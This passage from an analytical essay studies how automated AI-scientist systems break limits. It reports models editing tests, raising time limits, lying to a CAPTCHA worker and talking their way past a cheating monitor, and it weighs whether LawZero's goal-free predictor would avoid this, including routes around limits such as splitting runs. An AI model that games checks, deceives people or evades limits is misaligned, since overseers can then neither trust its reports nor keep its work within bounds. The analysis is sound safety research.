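Now suppose the system had broken an explicit ban, and that a system pursuing a result was ten times as likely to do this as one that wasn't. The odds that it was pursuing a result would be 10 to 4, a probability of 71 per cent. But a ratio of ten might be too high, because an edit that breaks a ban can still look like a repair. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was clearly told not to modify the tests, but it reversed a faulty one and left a comment explaining why the original was wrong.

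Repeated incidents don't always add much evidence either. Five edits that each doubled the odds would raise them to 32 to 4, a probability of 89 per cent, but only if the edits were independent evidence. If the same model misreads the same error message five times, that is closer to one piece of evidence than five.

### What gets reported

The ratio of two also assumes that someone picked a run at random and found an edit in it, but the builders looked back over many runs and described the most surprising ones. For two of their three templates, Lu and colleagues report 352 ideas that passed the novelty check, 209 of which completed their experiments.

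Suppose a system that only repairs errors raises its limit on 1 idea in 100, and a system that pursues results raises it on 2 in 100. Over 352 ideas, the chance of raising the limit at least once is 97 per cent for the first system and 99.9 per cent for the second. Learning only that the limit was raised would therefore increase the reader's probability that the system pursues results from 20 per cent to about 20.5 per cent.

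A count of the edits would be much more useful. If the ideas were independent, seven edits would raise the probability to about 49 per cent, and three would lower it to about 5 per cent. Lu and colleagues give no count, so either number is possible.

The same problem affects collections of incidents. Gathering anecdotes, as Dharna and colleagues did, is a sensible way to learn what can go wrong but can't show how often it does. People seldom retell uneventful runs or ordinary failures, such as the five of twelve ideas in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* that failed because of coding errors. *CodeScientist*, by contrast, has a known total of 250 attempts at 50 ideas under fixed limits on time and cost, so a count of attempts to get round those limits could be turned into a rate.

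Retelling can also remove details that make an incident less alarming. In 2023, news reports said OpenAI's GPT-4 had hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites. Dharna and colleagues point out that researchers had suggested hiring someone, supplied the account and operated the browser. The model did make up its own lie, telling the worker that it had a vision impairment.

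Reports can also understate the problem, because people miss some breaches. When Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models check transcripts of larger coding tasks for cheating, the models caught only 42 to 65 per cent of it. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 had justified its cheating by saying the program preserved compatibility with older software, and the monitor accepted this. Published incidents therefore overrepresent striking behaviour and probably underrepresent breaches that look like normal programming.

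### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Zhong and colleagues varied feedback and access, and Khursheed and colleagues varied training. A decisive experiment would test all four explanations with the same model and task.

The task could be to train a small image classifier under a two-hour limit, using a program that takes three hours. A shorter run would still answer the research question, so the model could solve the task honestly. The prompt would include the limit, the reason for it (protecting a shared computer), and permission for the model to report that it couldn't finish. Each version would differ from the baseline in one respect.

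| Version | What the researchers would do |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Show the model each result, have it build on its latest program, leave the limit in the experiment code, and use a model without reinforcement learning |
| No feedback | Have the model write all its programs before it sees any results |
| Selection | Have it build on the program with the highest score |
| Locked limit | Move the limit into the harness |
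| Reinforcement learning | First train the model by reinforcement learning on other coding tasks |

If feedback is the main cause, attempts to gain time should be much rarer when the model gets no feedback. Selection should make longer time limits spread, because longer training usually gives a more accurate classifier. If the limit is locked, the researchers would have to count failed attempts as well as successful ones. Otherwise they would be testing whether the lock works, as Atinafu and Cohen largely did.

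The version with reinforcement learning needs two copies of the model. One would train on tasks with sound scoring, and the other would train for the same number of steps on tasks whose scoring has loopholes. If both copies became more likely to break the limit, reinforcement learning itself would be a plausible cause. If only the second did, the cause would be what the training rewarded.

Finding a suitable model may be difficult. *From Rebound to Remedy* used Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to avoid earlier reinforcement learning that could have distorted its results, but models that small may be too weak to run a research project. A company could instead use a copy of a larger model saved before its reinforcement learning.

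The difficulty of the task also has to stay the same. Thaman found more gaming on harder versions of tasks, while Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easier problems. These results may be compatible, since Thaman's tasks could be solved honestly and the impossible problems could not. Still, either effect could hide the effect under study.

Researchers would need about 1,400 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 33 to 38 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need only about 60 to detect a gap as large as the one between DeepSeek's two models. They could start with a few hundred runs of each version to find any large effects, then combine the factors in pairs, because selection may make little difference until training or feedback has produced some breaches to select.

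## What the cases show about a predictor without goals

All ten cases relied on language models, and none used a predictor designed to have no goals. In March 2026, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues wrote in *The Scientist AI* that they were still building one at LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI that is safe by design. The cases are therefore only indirect evidence about such a predictor. How much they count depends on which part of each system caused the trouble and whether a laboratory built around the new predictor would contain the same part.

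### From predictions to experiments

The design comes from the Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives each one a probability. An inference machine then averages over the theories to estimate how likely an answer to a question is to be true. It keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer.

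Neither part chooses experiments, so the proposal adds an experiment generator. The more information an experiment is expected to provide, the more likely the generator is to suggest it.

The generator learns from imaginary experiments. The world model supplies a theory, and the inference machine supplies an outcome that the theory would lead to. A formula then gives the information in that outcome, in bits:

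log₂ (probability of the outcome under the theory ÷ probability of the outcome averaged over all theories)

In the bakery, suppose the theory is that heat harms the yeast and the experiment is the run at 45 °C. The outcome is a rise of 2 cm, which has a probability of 1 under this theory and 0.5 on average across the two theories. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, so the information is log₂ 2, or one bit. At 25 °C both theories predict 3 cm, so the ratio is 1 and the information is zero. A neural network learns from many such examples to estimate the expected information of new experiments without repeating the whole calculation each time.

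Training therefore does reward the generator, but the reward comes from the system's own predictions and doesn't require any real dough to rise. Unlike the predictor, the generator has a preference between a run at 25 °C and one at 45 °C.

Fornasiere and colleagues write that the system does not perform experiments or want new understanding. When two theories fit the past data equally well, it averages over both, and it has "no channel through which a user could instill" a drive to find out which is right. That seems correct for the predictor but too strong for a system built around it. The bakery's predictor would keep answering 5 cm when asked about 45 °C. But a user could ask for the rise under each theory, get 2 cm and 8 cm, and work out that a run at 45 °C would show which theory is right. A few lines of arithmetic outside the predictor are enough to make the whole system seek information.

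### Training on a fixed dataset

The 2026 paper describes how to train the predictor so that it doesn't pick up goals. Before training, software labels every record in the dataset. Direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else is labeled only as something somebody said. If a cookbook says that dough rises best at 35 °C, the dataset treats it as a fact only that the cookbook says so, and the predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. In a summary of an interview with Bengio, the podcast host Robert Wiblin describes the change as replacing "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

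Training is also consequence-invariant, which means that developers never select a predictor for the effects its predictions have on the world. The predictor is trained to match the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives from a fixed dataset and some initial assumptions. Nothing that happens after someone uses a prediction may affect the training objective, the updates or the choice of which saved version to keep. The predictor still learns to forecast the effects of its own predictions, and training penalises it for errors in those forecasts but not for the effects themselves.

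Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. A published forecast of "up" makes a move up more likely. A predictor with the goal of settling the number at 5 would lean towards "up" whenever it was below 5, including at 3 and −3. But the setup is symmetrical around zero, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat 3 and −3 as mirror images. If it leans towards "up" at −3, it must lean equally towards "down" at 3, so it can't steer the number to 5. It could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

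The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ R × C

If randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar training error, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training does not directly favour dangerous predictors. They expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated mistakes. For example, a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot might have to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1 predictor in 100 made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, since the theorem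 does not assume independence.

The argument protects a limit like the AI Scientist's much less. Raising a time limit from two hours to four takes one mistaken approval, which 1 predictor in 100 would give at the same odds. The paper covers harms that are unlikely to result from a single mistake, so the theorem is relevant to a broken time limit only when it is one step toward a larger harm.

### Why the incidents may not carry over

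The language models in the ten cases first learned to imitate human text, and developers then trained most of them on reward. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) links both kinds of training to unintended goals. The predictor would not start from an existing language model. Its consequence-invariant training excludes rewards for outcomes, and the labels on its data are meant to prevent imitation.

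The AI Scientist may have been imitating programmers when it raised its time limit. A predictor trained on the same code would learn only that programmers often raise limits after a time-out. If someone asked it whether a three-hour run would finish within two hours, it would give a probability close to zero. It could not edit the limit, because its only output is a probability. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, suggest that imitation may also explain misbehaviour that does not serve the user's goal, such as a model breaking safety rules to protect another AI.

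The gap between DeepSeek's two models suggests that reward matters too, although their training also differed in other ways. One participant in the discussion under the 2025 post by Bengio and colleagues ranks training methods by how likely they are to produce a dangerous agent. On this scale, the risk rises as training depends more on outcomes, measures them over longer periods, ties the system more closely to the world and puts more of the world between the model and the outcome. Training a system on a company's share price over several years would be at the top. Reinforcement learning for today's language models is many steps lower, and training that scores only the output is at the bottom.

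The automated scientists' models mostly come from the middle of this scale, while the proposed predictor would come from the bottom, so gaming rates like o3's are a poor guide to how the predictor would behave. Another participant agreed that methods lower on the scale probably produce less agency, but doubted that the safeguards would hold against a superhuman system. A third said that a safer method might need more computing power to reach the same ability, which could restore some of the agency.

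The case against transfer also applies only to the predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues do not require the component that generates ideas to be neutral in the same way. They accept that it may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the predictor will check them. In practice, that component could be a language model much like the AI Scientist's. The 2025 proposal also includes a short-term plan to fine-tune existing language models to check other systems' actions, and those models would retain the effects of their earlier training.

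### Why they may carry over

A laboratory built around the predictor would still choose experiments, run them and learn from the results. In the same discussion, one reader argued that the system is already an agent if people intend to carry out the experiments it suggests. A defender of the proposal replied that how people train a model determines whether it is an agent, and that nobody would train this one on the outcomes of its experiments. Another reader asked whether the model and the way people use it could together form an agent, even if neither was one alone.

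The defender's fullest answer was close to Kenton and colleagues' test. A dangerous agent selects its outputs to bring about a certain outcome, so it changes them if people plan to respond differently, whereas a truthful predictor gives the same answer however people plan to respond. This is a good reason to think that a predictor does not become an agent when people follow its advice. But the defender conceded that connecting a predictor to the world in a feedback loop could "in principle easily produce dangerous agency".

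Bengio and colleagues similarly concede that the whole system may be an agent even though the predictor is not. They call the code around the predictor a scaffold, which includes both the selector and the harness in an automated scientist. The scaffold may search the web, run programs and use other models, provided it chooses by explicit rules that people have audited. Lu and Bengio go further and have the scaffold receive a goal, make a plan and propose actions. The 2026 proof does not cover the safety of scaffolds that act as agents, so it does not cover an automated laboratory.

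Among the cases, FunSearch is the closest precedent for the planned predictor that Bengio describes in *Introducing LawZero* as "memoryless and state-less". FunSearch's model was also memoryless and stateless, but some of its programs still interfered with the scoring, so a readable goal and a model without memory were not enough to keep the loop within its bounds.

FunSearch's model wrote the programs that the harness ran, whereas the new predictor would only estimate probabilities, and another component would have to write the code. But a search through that component's proposals could still turn up harmful ones that the predictor misjudges. Suppose the predictor wrongly rates 1 harmful proposal in 100 as safe, and the other component writes 200 harmful proposals. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one harmful proposal is rated safe is 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A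 selector that favours high scores may then choose that proposal.

Nothing in the predictor's training would have encouraged that mistake. Bengio and colleagues argue that overconfident answers should become rare as training continues, but they don't expect them to disappear, and their argument doesn't cover queries designed to fool the predictor. Searching over many proposals can have much the same effect as such an attack, even if nobody intends it.

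### A menu that includes the time limit

The simplest case is a laboratory with an honest predictor and no language model. Experiments may run for up to two hours, and the selector picks whichever experiment should provide the most information. Experiment A takes one hour and should yield 0.4 bits. Experiment B takes three hours and should yield 1.0 bit, but it yields nothing if the harness stops it at two hours.

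The selector picks A. Someone then adds the option of running B with the limit raised to four hours. The table shows the value the selector assigns to each option, with and without a penalty for raising the limit.

| Option | No charge (bits) | Charge of 0.5 bits | Charge of 0.7 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B under the two-hour limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B with the limit raised to four hours | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

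Without a penalty, the selector raises the limit. It goes back to A only if the penalty is more than 0.6 bits, the difference between 1.0 and 0.4. The predictor and its estimates for A and B stay the same throughout.

One reason to doubt that the incidents carry over is that the trouble came from the menu and the selector. Both are short pieces of code that people can read before the first experiment, and deleting one line would solve the problem. Nobody could have found such a line in the AI Scientist, because its choice came from the parameters of a language model.

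The selector's formula is just as easy to change. If the selector maximised information per hour, it would choose A, at 0.4 bits an hour, over B, at 0.33, without any penalty or rule about the limit. But if B took 2.4 hours, it would yield 0.42 bits an hour, and the selector would raise the limit again.

The other side can reply that an honest predictor did not protect the limit. The loop also passes Kenton and colleagues' test, because it raises the limit only when doing so works. If the predictor learned that the harness would stop every experiment after two hours whatever the setting, its estimate for B with a raised limit would fall to zero and the selector would return to A. Nobody has shown that the AI Scientist would adapt in this way.

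The 2025 experiment generator would choose partly at random, but that doesn't solve the problem. If its chance of picking an option were proportional to the option's information, it would raise the limit 71 per cent of the time (1.0 ÷ 1.4). Over five separate choices from the same menu, it would almost certainly raise it at least once.

A penalty for raising the limit also lets the selector raise it whenever an experiment is informative enough, though the builders may have meant the limit as a rule. An experiment worth 1.5 bits would still be worth 0.8 after a penalty of 0.7, so the selector would raise the limit to run it. A ceiling in the harness would hold however informative the experiment was.

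In this example, a person added the option that raised the limit. A language model writing the menu might add that option itself, or one that is harder to recognise. For instance, it might propose running B in two 90-minute parts and saving the work in between. That would yield the full 1.0 bit without changing the limit, so the charge would not apply. But if the limit existed to save computing time, this option would defeat its purpose.

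The scaffold could use an honest predictor to estimate whether each option would use more than two hours of computing in total, and remove any option that probably would. The language model that wrote the menu might describe its own proposal favourably, but the predictor would have no goal that could bias its estimate.

Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail of this kind for releasing predictions. People define a harmful event, and the predictor estimates its odds if the system releases an answer and if it doesn't. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would multiply the odds by a set factor or more. The guardrail covers only harms that people thought to define. A laboratory that had listed damage to its equipment, but not excessive computing time, would not block the longer experiment. Small risks can also add up. Ten releases that each raise the odds by 10 per cent would together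 multiply them by about 2.6, and Bengio and colleagues leave the builders to check the total.

### When results enter the next dataset

The training dataset is fixed for only one round of training. Once a laboratory has run some experiments, its owners will want to train the next predictor on the results. The current predictor helped choose those experiments, so it also helped shape its successor's data. That looks like the feedback that consequence-invariant training is meant to exclude.

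Bengio and colleagues reply that the results can be used only as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a new round of training. By then the current predictor's training is over, so nothing could have rewarded it for influencing the new data. The next predictor is scored on how well it explains the larger dataset, whatever that contains.

To test this reply, suppose two predictors fit the original dataset equally well. One leads its laboratory to keep running A. The other overestimates the value of long experiments, so its laboratory keeps raising the limit to run B and makes more discoveries. The reply works if each laboratory only adds its results to the next dataset. The next predictor then learns more about A or B, but its training does not favour the overestimate, and more data about B might even correct it.

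It fails if the owners keep whichever predictor led to more discoveries, because they would then be selecting predictors for their consequences. After several rounds, the remaining predictors might be the ones whose mistakes raised limits most often. FunSearch selects programs in a similar loop. The 2026 paper's rule against using consequences forbids this, since it also covers the choice between saved versions. But people have to follow that rule, and a company would normally want to keep the version that worked best in practice.

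The reply also doesn't guarantee that the new records are accurate. The safety argument depends on nobody having arranged the data to produce a particular effect, and Bengio and colleagues think such an arrangement is very unlikely to arise by accident. But a badly run loop could distort the data without anyone planning it. If the bakery's loop had moved its camera closer to the dough, the inflated heights would have entered the dataset as direct measurements, and so as facts. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors in the records and recommend checks for suspicious ones, but a loop that kept its highest scores would repeat this error many times, always in the same direction.

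Missing results could mislead the next predictor too. Suppose a laboratory tests 40 recipes. 20 rise within the time limit, and the other 20 time out without the harness saving a result. The next dataset would contain only the 20 successes, and a predictor given only this dataset would greatly overestimate a new recipe's chance of success. If the harness recorded the time-outs, the predictor would estimate that chance at about a half.

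A wrong prediction can also prevent the experiment that would correct it. If the bakery's predictor wrongly estimated that a run at 45 °C would be uninformative, the selector would never choose that run, and no later dataset would include its result. Choosing a few experiments at random would eventually expose the mistake, though it would waste some dough.
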